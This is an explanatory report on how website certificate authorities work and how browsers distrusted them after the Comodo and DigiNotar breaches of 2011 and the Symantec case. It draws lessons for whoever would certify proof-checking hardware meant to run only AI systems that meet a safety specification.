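# Failures of website certificate authorities and how browsers remove them: the record, and what it means for certifying AI proof-checking hardware

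## How website certificates work and who decides which authorities to trust

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that digitally signs certificates to vouch that a public key belongs to a named website. Private companies run most CAs, and governments and other public bodies run some. When a browser opens an address that begins with "https", it needs the site's public key to set up an encrypted connection. The CA's signature gives it a reason to trust that the key belongs to the site and not to an eavesdropper in between. This system, called the Web PKI (public key infrastructure), relies on lists of approved CAs that a handful of software makers keep. Since 2011 those companies have removed many CAs from their lists, sometimes within days of a break-in and sometimes after years of argument about rule-breaking.

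### One connection, step by step

When someone opens her bank's website, the browser contacts the bank's server, which sends back a certificate. This small file holds the bank's domain name, the server's public key, a start date, an expiry date and a CA's signature over all of these. The server also signs part of the exchange with the matching private key, which it keeps secret. This second signature lets the browser confirm that it has reached the holder of the key and not someone who has merely copied the file, but it doesn't establish whether the certificate itself can be trusted.

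The signature on the bank's certificate normally comes from the holder of an intermediate certificate (also called a subordinate CA certificate), which a CA higher up has signed and which lets its holder issue certificates. The browser checks the bank's certificate with the public key in the intermediate, checks the intermediate with the public key in the certificate above it, and continues until it reaches a root certificate. A root is a CA's top-level certificate, which the CA signs with its own key. That signature therefore proves nothing to an outsider, and the browser accepts the root only because a copy came with the software. The list of roots that a program accepts in this way is its root store.

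Servers are supposed to send the intermediate certificate along with their own, but some don't. Many browsers then fetch it from the CA, which slows the connection and, as Mozilla (2019) pointed out, lets the CA see which of its customers' sites someone is visiting. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, therefore sends the known intermediates to Firefox in advance.

The extra layer protects the root key, which a CA can keep offline and use a few times a year while it signs customers' certificates with the intermediate's key. If a thief gets the intermediate's key, the CA can cancel that certificate and sign another. Replacing a root takes much longer. According to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, a new one typically takes two to three years to enter the major root stores. Mozilla and Microsoft forbid CAs to sign customers' certificates directly with a root.

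Besides verifying the signatures, the browser checks that the name in the certificate matches the address. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, lists Chrome's other checks. The current date must fall between the start and expiry dates, the key and the signature algorithm must be strong enough, the certificate's stated purposes must include securing websites, and the chain must not pass through a blocked CA. If the chain ends in one of Google's approved roots, Chrome also enforces a maximum lifetime and requires evidence that the CA has logged the certificate publicly. The maximum was 398 days when the project last updated the page, in November 2025, though CAs and browser makers had by then voted to shorten it.

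### Any root can sign for any domain

None of these checks depends on which CA the bank picked. Even if the bank bought its certificate from a careful firm in its own country, if another CA anywhere signs a certificate that pairs the bank's domain with a stranger's key, the browser finds a valid chain to a root in its store and shows no warning. The certificate format treats limits on names as optional, so the browser enforces a limit only if someone has written one into the CA's certificate or into the browser. This openness has practical advantages, since a site can change supplier overnight and nobody has to keep a register of which CA may certify whom. Government CAs are a partial exception, because Microsoft's *Program Requirements* limit their website certificates to top-level domains that the government itself issues.

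The consequence for risk takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose that n authorities each fail with probability p in a given year, where failing means that somebody obtains a working certificate for a domain that he does not control. One authority gets through the year with probability 1 − p. If the failures are independent, all n get through with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is

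1 − (1 − p)^n.

With n = 100 and p = 1%, this comes to about 63% a year. With p = 0.1%, it is about 9.5% a year and about 63% over ten years. These values of n and p are assumptions. The 100 is a round number, not a count of CAs, and nobody outside the CAs can know p accurately.

The chance of failure surely differs from one CA to the next, and that variation matters more than the average. If 99 authorities each have a 0.1% chance of failing and one has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 27%, against about 9% for the 99 alone. A bank does little to reduce this risk by choosing its own CA well, because its exposure depends on the worst CA in the trust store.

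The formula also assumes that CAs fail independently, which is doubtful because they buy the same software and hire the same auditors. If their failures tend to come together, the chance of at least one failure in a year is lower than the formula gives (it is p in the limiting case, where all fail or none does), but a failure can then leave sites with no sound CA to move to. To carry out an attack, the holder of a false certificate must also divert the victim's traffic to his own server, which is easier for a government or a network operator than for an ordinary criminal.

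The count n includes any outside organisation that holds an unrestricted intermediate, because it can sign for any domain just as the root's owner can. A CA can also gain trust through cross-signing, in which one CA signs another's certificate, so that software that accepts the first will accept the second. Google, for example, requires a CA replacing an old root to sign the new root with the old one, so that copies of Chrome that no longer receive updates will still accept the new certificates. But cross-signing can also bring a CA into browsers whose makers have never approved it. Version 3.1 of Mozilla's root store policy therefore requires CAs to disclose, within seven days and before the new CA issues anything, every intermediate and cross-signed certificate capable of issuing working website certificates. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) goes further and requires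 three weeks' notice and Google's express approval before a CA cross-signs for an organisation outside Chrome's store.

Google is also shrinking its root store. From 15 September 2027, it will include at most two roots for each CA owner. That leaves fewer keys to guard but the same number of organisations, so if the risk lies mainly in how an organisation behaves, the limit will hardly reduce it.

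### Who keeps the lists

A root program is the team and policy that determine which CAs enter, stay in or leave a root store. Opera and Cisco have such programs, as the Linux Foundation's *The View from Here* notes, but four others make these decisions for most people who browse the web.

- Mozilla decides for Firefox, and its list has a wider reach, because Mozilla distributes it in a free software library that other companies build into their products. It discusses new applicants in public.
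- Apple decides which roots ship in its operating systems. It also decides in effect for Chrome on the iPhone, since Apple's policies keep Google from using Chrome's own store there.
- Microsoft decides for Windows. It can also tell a CA to revoke a particular certificate, and the CA then has 24 hours to comply or to ask for an exception.
- Google decides for Chrome. The browser used to rely on whatever list the operating system supplied, until Google switched it to a store of its own, on Windows and macOS from version 108 and on other systems a little later.

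Private organizations decide which certificate authorities (CAs) browsers trust, and few formal rules limit their decisions. Mozilla reserves the right to remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason". A CA may appeal, but the appeal goes to a Mozilla committee. Google and Microsoft also reserve the final decision for themselves.

The common rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, which its *Bylaws* describe as a voluntary gathering of certificate issuers and software suppliers with no corporate status. Its members vote on the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for issuing and revoking website certificates, and change them often. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements* (2026) had reached version 2.2.9 by August 2026, with a further amendment out for review. The Forum cannot punish anyone, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* bind a CA only once software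 suppliers adopt and enforce them. The root programs adopt them and add rules of their own. Mozilla puts its own policy first wherever the two conflict, while Google holds that no single organisation, itself included, may grant a CA an exception from the Forum's text.

Auditors check whether CAs keep the rules. They work under either WebTrust, for which the Canadian accountants' body keeps a list of enrolled practitioners, or the standards of ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. An auditor can report a breach but cannot remove a CA. Auditing begins with the key ceremony, the scripted and witnessed procedure in which a CA creates its signing keys. This normally happens inside a hardware security module (HSM), a device built to create and use private keys without letting them out. From then on, Mozilla and Google require full audits at least once a year, with no gaps,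 for as long as the root stays in their stores.

The value of a clean audit is open to question, because the CA arranges its own audit and the public report is mostly a conclusion. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary WebTrust and ETSI reports give only limited insight into the CA's controls and how the auditor tested them. For audit periods that start on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla will also require a Detailed Controls Report, in which the auditor describes the tests, their results and any exceptions. CAs must hand it over within 30 days if Mozilla asks. Mozilla will keep it confidential, so outside researchers will see no more than they do now.

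The root programs share records through the Common CA Database (CCADB), which Mozilla created and runs and which Google, Microsoft, Apple and Cisco also use. CAs must enter their roots, intermediates, policy documents and audit statements there. Under the rules of the CCADB (2026), an audit statement is due within 92 days of the end of the audit period and must cover the incidents that occurred or remained open during it. Under these rules, a qualified audit, in which the auditor records failures, is generally not in itself a reason for removal. That seems sensible, because auditors would have a strong reason to find nothing if reporting failures would destroy their client. The database has no powers of its own, but a CA that neglects its entries gives the root programs grounds to remove it.

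CAs must also report their own breaches in public. In a March briefing to the Forum, *Mozilla News*, Wilson (2026) counted 75 compliance incidents on Mozilla's dashboard. Nineteen were audit findings, 14 were failures to disclose something on time, and 17 were cases of mis-issuance, meaning that a CA issued a certificate that broke the rules, whether or not anyone was harmed. The count cannot be used as p in the formula above, because it includes incidents that never endangered anybody and omits those nobody has noticed. Wilson also reported that the causes were shifting from manual errors by staff to automated systems whose designers had translated the rules badly.

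### Seeing a bad certificate, and cancelling it

Until the 2010s, a false certificate could easily go unseen by everyone except its victim. Certificate Transparency (CT) addresses this with public append-only logs, in which browsers require CAs to record website certificates. Before it issues a certificate, the CA sends a log a precertificate, a near-copy with a marker that makes browsers reject it. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed commitment, with date and time, to record the certificate. The CA usually puts SCTs from more than one log into the finished certificate, and Chrome rejects a certificate from an approved CA without them. Since 15 June 2026, Google has also required CAs to log the precertificate before they issue the certificate itself. Mozilla treats a logged precertificate as a binding intent to issue, so a faulty one counts as mis-issuance even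 if the final certificate never exists. Anyone can search the logs, and a domain's owner can watch them for certificates they did not order. CT does not stop such a certificate from working, so someone has to notice the entry and act on it.

The obvious response to a bad certificate is for the CA to revoke it, which tells browsers to stop accepting it before it expires. CAs publish revocations in two ways, and neither works well at the scale of the web. The first is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a file of the certificates a CA has cancelled. Chromium reports that some of these lists approach 100 megabytes, too much to download before showing a page. They may also be out of date, since Mozilla requires a new list only every seven days. The second is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser ask the CA about a single certificate when it connects to a site.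 The request reveals to the CA which site the user is visiting, and the answer may come late or not at all. Browsers have generally loaded the page when no answer arrives, because otherwise an outage at a CA would take its customers' sites offline. But an attacker who can intercept the connection between the user and the site can usually block the answer too, so the check tends to fail against the attacks it is meant to stop.

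Browser makers have responded by collecting revocations themselves and pushing them to users. By default, Google's list, the CRLSet, blocks every revoked CA certificate that Chrome would otherwise accept, but it blocks revoked website certificates only when the CA's stated reason is a compromised key or withdrawn privileges. A website certificate revoked as "superseded" keeps working in Chrome until it expires. Mozilla's OneCRL does a similar job for intermediate certificates, and Mozilla's CRLite compresses the revocations of website certificates so that Firefox can check them locally. Wilson has proposed sorting the official revocation reasons into security problems and administrative housekeeping, partly to keep CRLite small and up to date. Much other software, including command-line tools, phone apps and household devices, receives none of these lists. Chromium's preferred remedy is certificates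 so short-lived that revoking them hardly matters.

### Ways of withdrawing trust

Revocation depends on the CA to cancel its own certificates, so when the CA itself is the problem, the root programs have to act. A root program can distrust a CA, which means it stops accepting the CA's certificates, either at once or from a set date. Some forms of distrust are stricter than others.

The mildest measure is to block a single certificate or intermediate through one of the pushed lists. Blocking a website's certificate breaks only that site, while blocking an intermediate breaks every site beneath it, from a handful to millions. The root program must know which certificate to block, so this doesn't help when a CA cannot tell which certificates an intruder has signed. Microsoft's strongest form of blocking, called Disallow, also prevents users from reinstalling the certificate by hand.

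A root program can also keep a CA in the store but restrict it to some domains, such as those of one country. Its certificates then stop working for sites outside those domains, its customers inside them are unaffected, and a thief who steals its keys can attack only sites in those domains. Programs can limit a root's purposes as well. Mozilla can withdraw a root's approval for websites but keep it for email, and Microsoft can remove approved uses one at a time.

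A root program can also set a cutoff date, accepting certificates that a CA issued up to that day and refusing any issued later. Existing sites keep working, and their owners have until their certificates expire to find another supplier. Microsoft (2025) set a cutoff of 16 April 2025 for the roots of the American firm Entrust. Google also favours this method for routine retirements, and removes the root once no valid certificates from before the cutoff remain.

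The CA itself writes the start date in a certificate, so a dishonest CA, or a thief with its key, can backdate certificates to get around a cutoff. Chrome therefore goes by the timestamps in the SCTs, which come from the logs. A cutoff also leaves in force any bad certificate that the CA issued earlier and nobody has found, so it suits a careless CA better than one that has lost control of its keys.

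The last resort is to remove the root. Every certificate beneath it stops working at once, and the website owners, who have usually done nothing wrong, must quickly replace theirs. On Windows, removal can also affect signed software, so Microsoft has a variant called Disable, which still accepts signatures timestamped before the cutoff. If another CA in the store has cross-signed the removed one, browsers may still find a valid chain, and the root program must block the cross-signed certificate too. Some removals are routine. Mozilla now withdraws website approval from any root whose key is more than 15 years old; fourteen roots lost it in 2026 under the transition schedule, and nineteen more are due to lose it in April 2027.

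These measures work only in software that receives them and can apply them. Chrome normally receives an updated root store within about a day of its release, without a browser update. Microsoft (2020) acknowledged that Windows versions before Windows 10 cannot apply a cutoff date, so those versions still accept certificates issued after it. Mozilla implements some restrictions wholly or partly in its own software rather than in its root list, so a company that copies only the list may fully trust a CA that Firefox trusts only in part.

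Browsers can credibly threaten to remove a CA only if websites can switch to another one quickly, and the root programs have also been working on that. Mozilla now requires CAs to keep plans for mass revocation and to warn customers against using public certificates on systems that could not cope with sudden replacement. From March 2027, Google will require CAs to offer automated issuance for every type of website certificate.

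Some researchers have proposed proof-checking hardware, chips that would run an AI system only if a mathematical proof shows that it meets a stated safety specification. Someone would have to sign a statement that a given chip works this way, and people who never see the chip would rely on that signature, much as a bank's customer relies on a CA she has never heard of. The signer would hold power similar to a root CA's, perhaps with fewer rivals and with customers who could not quickly replace their hardware. The history of CAs is the nearest thing to a record of how such a signer might fare. It includes how CAs have lost or abused their power, who found out, and what it took to remove that power.

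## Comodo, 2011: fraudulent certificates through a reseller, and the problem of delegated issuance

On 15 March 2011 an attacker used a stolen password to obtain nine certificates from Comodo, a large CA whose certificate business now trades as Sectigo. Most were for some of the best-known sites on the web, and they chained to a root that the major browsers accepted. The attacker got in through a partner that checked applicants on Comodo's behalf. Comodo found no sign that he had reached its own systems or signing keys.

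### The stolen account

The partner was a registration authority (RA), a firm that checks whether applicants are entitled to certificates. The CA relies on that check when it signs. Comodo (2011) didn't name the firm in its incident report, and Hallam-Baker (2011), in *The Recent RA Compromise*, a post on Comodo's blog, said only that it was in southern Europe. Netcraft, a British company that monitors websites, noticed that the false certificates all listed GTI Group Corporation as the organisational unit. A division of that group, the Italian firm GlobalTrust, had been a Comodo partner since 2006. GlobalTrust's founder told Netcraft that his firm was not the one breached. But a man claiming to be the attacker had named the website InstantSSL.it, and Comodo later told Mozilla that the breached partner ran that site.

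The same man said he got in through a flaw on InstantSSL.it that let him pass commands to its database. On the server, he said, he found a program file that the partner used to place orders with Comodo, and it contained the username and password. According to a Mozilla employee, Comodo said these claims were broadly accurate and that the partner had written the file without its knowledge (Markham 2011, *Responses from Comodo*).

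With the password, the attacker created a new user ID and quickly submitted his orders, as if from a prepared list. He requested certificates for mail.google.com, www.google.com, login.skype.com, login.live.com (Microsoft's sign-in page) and addons.mozilla.org, and three for login.yahoo.com. The ninth certificate named "global trustee", which is not a valid address.

An internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost at once, and the attacker was still using the account when staff suspended it. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), Comodo's system issued the certificates between 6 and 8 pm. Comodo's revocation list dates the revocations from 19:04 to 20:19 GMT, and the company's servers received the first query about any of the nine certificates at 21:39. The only one Comodo could be sure the attacker had collected was a Yahoo certificate, which appeared briefly on a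 server in Iran. He later showed that he had collected at least one more by publishing the addons.mozilla.org certificate with its private key.

Comodo had concluded that the breach was probably a "state-driven attack", since the main internet address was in Tehran and the targets were communication services, which interest a government more than a thief. Hallam-Baker was more cautious and said the Iranian addresses might be a false trail. The man who published the key said he worked alone. The key proves that he took part, but not that nobody helped him or received copies.

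### Eight days before the public knew

Comodo told Microsoft and Mozilla on 16 March, the day after the attack. Revocation alone would not protect users, because an attacker who controls the victim's connection can usually block the revocation check, and the browser then accepts the certificate anyway. Microsoft (2011) acknowledged this about Internet Explorer. So the browser makers wrote the serial numbers of the fraudulent certificates into their software. Google released its update to Chrome on 17 March, Mozilla released new versions of Firefox on 22 March, and Microsoft published its advisory on 23 March. Phones and other devices took longer. Windows Phone 7 owners began to receive the block in May and owners of the Zune HD music player in July, when Microsoft still had no update ready for its Kin phones.

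Mozilla's engineers had to trust Comodo's account of which certificates to block, and at first that account was wrong. dveditz's *Deal with bogus certs issued by Comodo partner*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker, records their work. Comodo had reported seven certificates. Markham noticed two more revocations in the middle of the same batch on Comodo's revocation list and asked by phone whether they were related. A Comodo manager told him it was a coincidence. They were in fact the two extra Yahoo certificates, and Mozilla had to rebuild a version of Firefox it had already prepared.

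Comodo had signed the fraudulent certificates directly with a root, so Mozilla had no intermediate certificate to block. Blocking the root would have broken every legitimate site whose certificate depended on it, so browser makers had to count the fraudulent certificates and block them individually.

Jacob Appelbaum, a developer at the Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous use, discovered the incident on his own before the public was told. On the evening of 16 March he noticed that Chromium's public source code had gained a list of blocked certificate serial numbers. As he explains in the Tor Project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011), he then downloaded the revocation lists of nearly every known CA, searched them for those numbers and found them all in Comodo's. He agreed to keep quiet until 22 March, when Mozilla planned to release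 Firefox 4. Comodo and Microsoft then wanted another day so that Microsoft could finish its own update. Mozilla's *Firefox Blocking Fraudulent Certificates* (2011) first disclosed the incident publicly on the 22nd, without naming the affected sites, and Comodo published its report the next day.

Mozilla delayed disclosure for two reasons. It feared that attackers who knew a block was coming would stop users from downloading it. Also, the only advice it could have given in the meantime, to distrust Comodo or refuse any site whose revocation check failed, would have broken much of the web. The first reason looks weak, since the attacker already held working certificates and probably knew from his own queries that Comodo had revoked them. The secrecy kept his possible victims uninformed. Mozilla soon called its silence "the wrong decision".

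Nobody has shown that the certificates were used against a victim. Comodo's evidence on this came from its status servers, which received queries only from two neighbouring Iranian addresses and from companies running tests. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attacker intercepting traffic would probably have blocked such queries. Mozilla reported no sign of blocking in Iran or elsewhere, which makes Comodo's evidence somewhat stronger. EFF (2011), the American digital-rights group, judged that the incident came close to an internet-wide security meltdown.

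### Why Comodo kept its roots

Comodo had a similar failure in 2008, when a reseller named Certstar issued a certificate for Mozilla's own domain to someone with no right to it. Comodo then promised that, whatever a partner said, it would send an email to an address at the domain and wait for a reply. It told Mozilla that it had added this check for "the vast majority" of partners. Markham later put the figure at 91%, and noted that the attacker claimed to have broken into three partners before he found one he could use. So the check probably worked where it existed, but the 9% of partners without it left the attacker a way in.

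Browser makers therefore had grounds to remove Comodo, and people debated removal at length in Schultze's *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack* (2011), a thread on Mozilla's public policy list. Kathleen Wilson, who handled CA matters for Mozilla, wrote that she was extremely concerned about Comodo's history and that withdrawing trust was one possible result. She weighed this against the company's conduct. Comodo had caught the attack itself and cancelled the certificates within hours, so it could easily have said nothing, but it reported the incident knowing that its record might lead to its removal.

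Schultze answered that this would teach CAs to neglect their checks and confess afterwards. Mozilla had believed Comodo's earlier promise without any means of verifying it, and he asked what would be different this time. He also asked for a public list of every RA, which Kathleen Wilson was reluctant to require. Peter Gutmann, a cryptographer, asked how anyone could know that Comodo hadn't missed dozens of similar break-ins.

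## DigiNotar, 2011: a full compromise and removal within days

In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of every server from which DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, issued certificates. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July but told neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government, although many public services relied on its certificates. Comodo, by contrast, had told browser makers about its own break-in within a day. The problem came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that his browser had shown him. By then someone had been intercepting Iranians' connections to Google for more than three weeks. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within about a week, and on 20 September a court declared it bankrupt.

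DigiNotar began in 1998 as a joint venture of notaries, and the security firm Vasco bought it early in 2011. Besides ordinary website certificates, it sold "qualified" certificates, which people could use to sign documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. It also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch state's scheme. These certificates chained to a root that belonged to the state, so removing DigiNotar's own root did not affect them.

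### From a web server to the signing keys

DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a room that staff could enter only with a hand scan and a PIN. It divided its network into 24 segments and put the CA servers in one that nobody could reach directly from the internet. The fullest account of how this failed is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. *Black Tulip* found that the network layout followed good practice but that the firewall allowed many exceptions between segments.

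The intruder got in on 17 June through two public web servers that ran an outdated program with known flaws. He installed scripts there to pass files between the internet and DigiNotar's internal machines. One of the web servers held the password to a database in the office network, and later that day he was using an account on the database server. He spent two weeks cracking passwords and scanning for a way further in, and on 1 July he reached the network segment with the CA servers. These had no direct connection to the internet, so he tunnelled through machines he already controlled and could then work on the CA servers as if he were sitting at the screen.

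All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's username and password gave access to all of them. In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) judged that password weak enough to find by automated guessing. He also found no antivirus software on the servers his team examined, some of which held hacking tools that such software normally detects.

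The last barrier was the hardware security module that held DigiNotar's signing keys, which would use a key only after an employee inserted a smartcard and typed a PIN. But several of DigiNotar's CAs published revocation lists automatically, and each list needed a signature, so their keys were active all the time. The device signed whatever the captured servers sent it, so the intruder did not need to copy a key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could clear only one CA, which served card payments in shops and whose smartcard, according to DigiNotar, had stayed in a vault throughout.

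The intruder first tried to issue certificates on 2 July and experimented for a week. At 13:05 on Sunday 10 July, he succeeded with one for *.google.com, where the asterisk stands for any name under google.com. He issued 283 certificates that day. The logs show another 124 on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, the day after DigiNotar discovered him. DigiNotar said it had by then taken steps to keep the last batch from getting out.

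### Why nobody knows the total

These total 531 certificates, many of them near-duplicates, with 53 different common names (the field that usually holds the site's address) and 140 different distinguished names (the fuller entry, with organisation and place). The targets included Google, Skype, Facebook, Twitter, the Tor Project, the CIA, MI6 and Mossad. Another 187 had names such as "VeriSign Root CA", but none of the 333 certificates that Fox-IT recovered had the marking that allows a certificate to issue others.

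In September 2011 Prins put the total at 531 false certificates and saw no sign of more. A year later Hoogstraaten and colleagues treated that number as a minimum. They had recognised the false certificates by their conspicuous names, so they would have missed one issued to an obscure Dutch firm. The logs were on the compromised servers, where the intruder could edit them, and someone had switched off logging on one server for eight hours. The investigators also found 236 serial numbers that they could not match to any certificate, though software faults may have produced some of these numbers. They found the serial number of the certificate used against Google's users only in a deleted file.

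The investigators could not vouch for DigiNotar's older certificates because the CA software may have allowed the intruder to copy everything in a legitimate certificate except its key. Such a copy would have the same serial number and dates as the original, so browsers could not use a list of bad serial numbers or a cutoff date to tell them apart. Browser makers had been able to block Comodo's nine certificates individually, but nobody could compile a complete list of DigiNotar's bad certificates.

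### When DigiNotar knew

DigiNotar had an automatic daily test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately flagged the false certificates. If it had been running on 11 July, staff would probably have found the first batch eight days earlier.

Some accounts date the discovery to 19 June, probably because the interim report's timeline gives that date. The interim report's text and the final report both give 19 July. The June date cannot be right, because the test found false certificates and none existed until 10 July. The error makes the company's silence seem a month longer than it was. Prins also dated the revocation of a Google certificate to 29 July. If he meant the one used in Iran, that date is probably also a month too early, because DigiNotar's own server still reported the certificate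 as valid on the evening of 29 August.

DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates on 19 July, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. The total, 332, is the number Fox-IT later recovered from the databases, so the company had apparently revoked all the false certificates it could see. On 27 July an outside security firm reported that the intruder had compromised a CA server. The next day DigiNotar found that somebody in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate, but it still believed that it had contained the incident.

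### The interception in Iran

Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker diverted Google's users to his own server by poisoning the caches of Iranian name servers, the machines that translate a site's name into a numerical address. Name servers keep copies of recent answers for a limited time. If an attacker floods one with forged answers, it may store a forgery and send every user who asks to the wrong machine until the copy expires. That would explain why the attack came in waves, and why it also affected people who sent their traffic abroad through Tor or a virtual private network but still looked up names locally. The investigators could not confirm the method without detailed knowledge of Iran's networks.

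Google's users then reached a server that their browsers accepted as genuine. The attacker could read their mail and capture their passwords and login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. He could use a cookie to open a user's mailbox himself, and then reset that user's Facebook or Twitter passwords through it. He could also access documents and location records stored with Google.

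The estimate of the number of victims comes from the logs of DigiNotar's OCSP server, which answered browsers' revocation checks. Fox-IT searched the logs for the serial number of the Google certificate and found that the server had answered "good" 654,313 times to 298,140 different internet addresses between 30 July and 29 August. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and heavy use began on 4 August. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people, because a household or office may share one address, one person may use several, and some older browsers never made the check.

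The attacker could probably have blocked these queries but let them through, perhaps because the answers helped him. Under the standard of the time, an OCSP server returned "good" for any serial number that had not been revoked, even one it had no record of. The revocation check therefore reassured the victims, and it also left the only record of how many victims there were.

Chrome exposed the certificate because it had a built-in list of the keys expected for Google's own sites, a technique called key pinning. The browser rejected DigiNotar's certificate even though the chain was valid. A customer of the Iranian provider ParsOnline saw the warning and asked about it on a Google support forum. If the attacker had chosen a site whose keys were not on Chrome's list, the attack might have lasted much longer.

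The evidence points towards Iran but does not settle who was responsible. A script on one CA server contained a boast and a Persian phrase that had also turned up after the Comodo attack. Somebody calling himself ComodoHacker later signed a program with the Google certificate's private key, so he at least had access to it. On 24 July the intruder forgot to hide behind another machine and for five seconds revealed the address of a home internet subscriber in Iran. The first status checks on the Google certificate came from another address that had earlier connected to the scripts on DigiNotar's web server. That links the break-in to the interception but does not establish whether one person did both or whether a government was behind them.

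### Removal, day by day

On Monday 29 August Google received several reports of the attack. Germany's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT, which contacted DigiNotar, and the company revoked the Google certificate that evening. Mozilla then issued an update that removed DigiNotar's root but still accepted certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the Dutch state's root. According to Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), the Dutch government had asked for this exemption, and GOVCERT had assured Mozilla that DigiNotar issued these certificates separately and that the intruder had not compromised them.

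The exemption caused an argument in Mozilla's bug tracker. One contributor thought it looked very bad and contradicted the decision to remove the root. A reviewer wanted to reword a note in the code, "By request of the Dutch government", because it suggested that Mozilla had given in to pressure. Mozilla replied that the exemption was justified. But the Dutch assurance was poorly supported. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, found that the responsible directorate at the interior ministry had merely assumed that DigiNotar kept the two environments apart.

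On 31 August Google blocked the known false serial numbers in Chrome. The next day, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its OCSP server to return "revoked" for any certificate missing from the company's records. On Friday 2 September Fox-IT established that the intruder had also controlled the server that issued the state's certificates. It had no proof that he had issued false ones there, but could not rule it out because it had found two unexplained serial numbers. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla dropped the exemption that day. On Saturday the government publicly renounced DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not yet acted followed.

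DigiNotar reported the break-in to the police on 5 September, 48 days after discovering it. A day later, Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) announced a second update. It marked the root and several intermediates as explicitly distrusted, because certificates might still validate through a cross-signature after the root was deleted.

Mozilla said it treated DigiNotar more harshly than Comodo because it had no confidence that the problem had been contained and because DigiNotar had failed to notify it. The two cases differ on both points, so comparing them does not show how much the silence alone contributed to the harsher treatment. If DigiNotar had disclosed the breach in July, browser makers would probably have removed its roots anyway, because it could not list what the intruder had signed. But they could have done so before the mass interception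 began on 4 August.

### What the audits missed

DigiNotar had passed its audits. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's network-security agency ENISA, reports that an independent auditor checked the company every year against the ETSI standard for CAs, and that DigiNotar's website displayed a statement of compliance until shortly before the paper appeared. Dirkx dates the last audit report to March 2011, three months before the break-in. By his account, the ministry trusted the auditor, and so did the telecoms regulator OPTA, which normally asked for the report around August and had not yet done so. Auditors examined the whole company only once every three years and parts of it in between, and they never came unannounced. Nobody in government paid much attention to whether they tested the technology or mainly reviewed management procedures.

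That difference may explain how DigiNotar passed. The locked room, the rule that two people approve each certificate and the network diagram would have impressed a visitor. Somebody would have had to try to break in or inspect the machines to find the weak password and the outdated web servers. A security firm did regularly run such tests for DigiNotar, and Prins identifies it as the same firm that investigated the breach in July.

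DigiNotar's clean audit report gave browser makers and the Dutch state no warning about this CA. DigiNotar found the break-in by comparing its certificates with office records, and a check in Chrome exposed the certificate that this comparison had missed. One failure cannot show that audits are useless, since nobody can count the break-ins they have prevented.

### What quick removal cost

Removing DigiNotar took the browser makers little work, and most of the burden fell on the Dutch state. People used DigiNotar's certificates to log in to government services and to register vehicles and property. Dirkx found that before the crisis the government did not know how many of these certificates each public body had or what they were for, so it could not tell what would stop working. The government persuaded Microsoft to delay its update in the Netherlands for a week. Dutch Windows users kept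 their access to public services, but for that week their computers went on trusting a CA that an intruder had controlled.

The government activated its national crisis organisation on the afternoon of 2 September and, by agreement with Vasco, ran DigiNotar's certificate operations from 3 September. Dirkx calls this takeover a leap in the dark because its legal basis was unclear. Public bodies and companies then worked flat out for almost two weeks to keep essential digital services from failing, according to *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie).

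They succeeded, and Dirkx reports no great disruption to services. He attributes this partly to luck, because the bad news came on a Friday, which left a weekend for the most urgent work, and officials had just taken part in a cyberattack exercise. DigiNotar's remaining qualified and government certificates were not all revoked until 28 September, eight days after the bankruptcy. Even in November, when most of the others went out of use, those for the tax administration stayed in use because it had added safeguards and accepted the remaining risk.

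ENISA pointed out that removing a large CA would have been far more disruptive. It put Comodo's share of the world market at about a quarter and wrote that CAs of that size are arguably too large to fail. Mozilla came close to the same argument in March when it warned that distrusting Comodo would break much of the web, though it did not give size as a reason for sparing Comodo.

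## Symantec, 2015 to 2018: removing one of the largest authorities in stages

In September 2015 Google found that Symantec, an American security-software company and one of the world's largest CAs, had issued a certificate for Google's own domain. Symantec sold certificates under its own name and under several brands it had bought, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. Chrome began rejecting the last certificates from these brands in October 2018, after Symantec had sold the business. The browser makers acted because they no longer believed that Symantec knew what it and its partners were signing. There was no known break-in, and nobody has shown that an attacker used any of the faulty certificates.

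### Test certificates for other people's domains

The certificate was an extended validation (EV) certificate. For EV certificates, the CA checks the applicant's legal identity as well as its control of the domain, and browsers at the time displayed the owner's name in the address bar. Chrome already required CAs to log all EV certificates issued from 1 January 2015. SecurityWeek reported that in mid-September Google searched the CT logs and found a google.com precertificate from Symantec's Thawte brand that Google had never requested.

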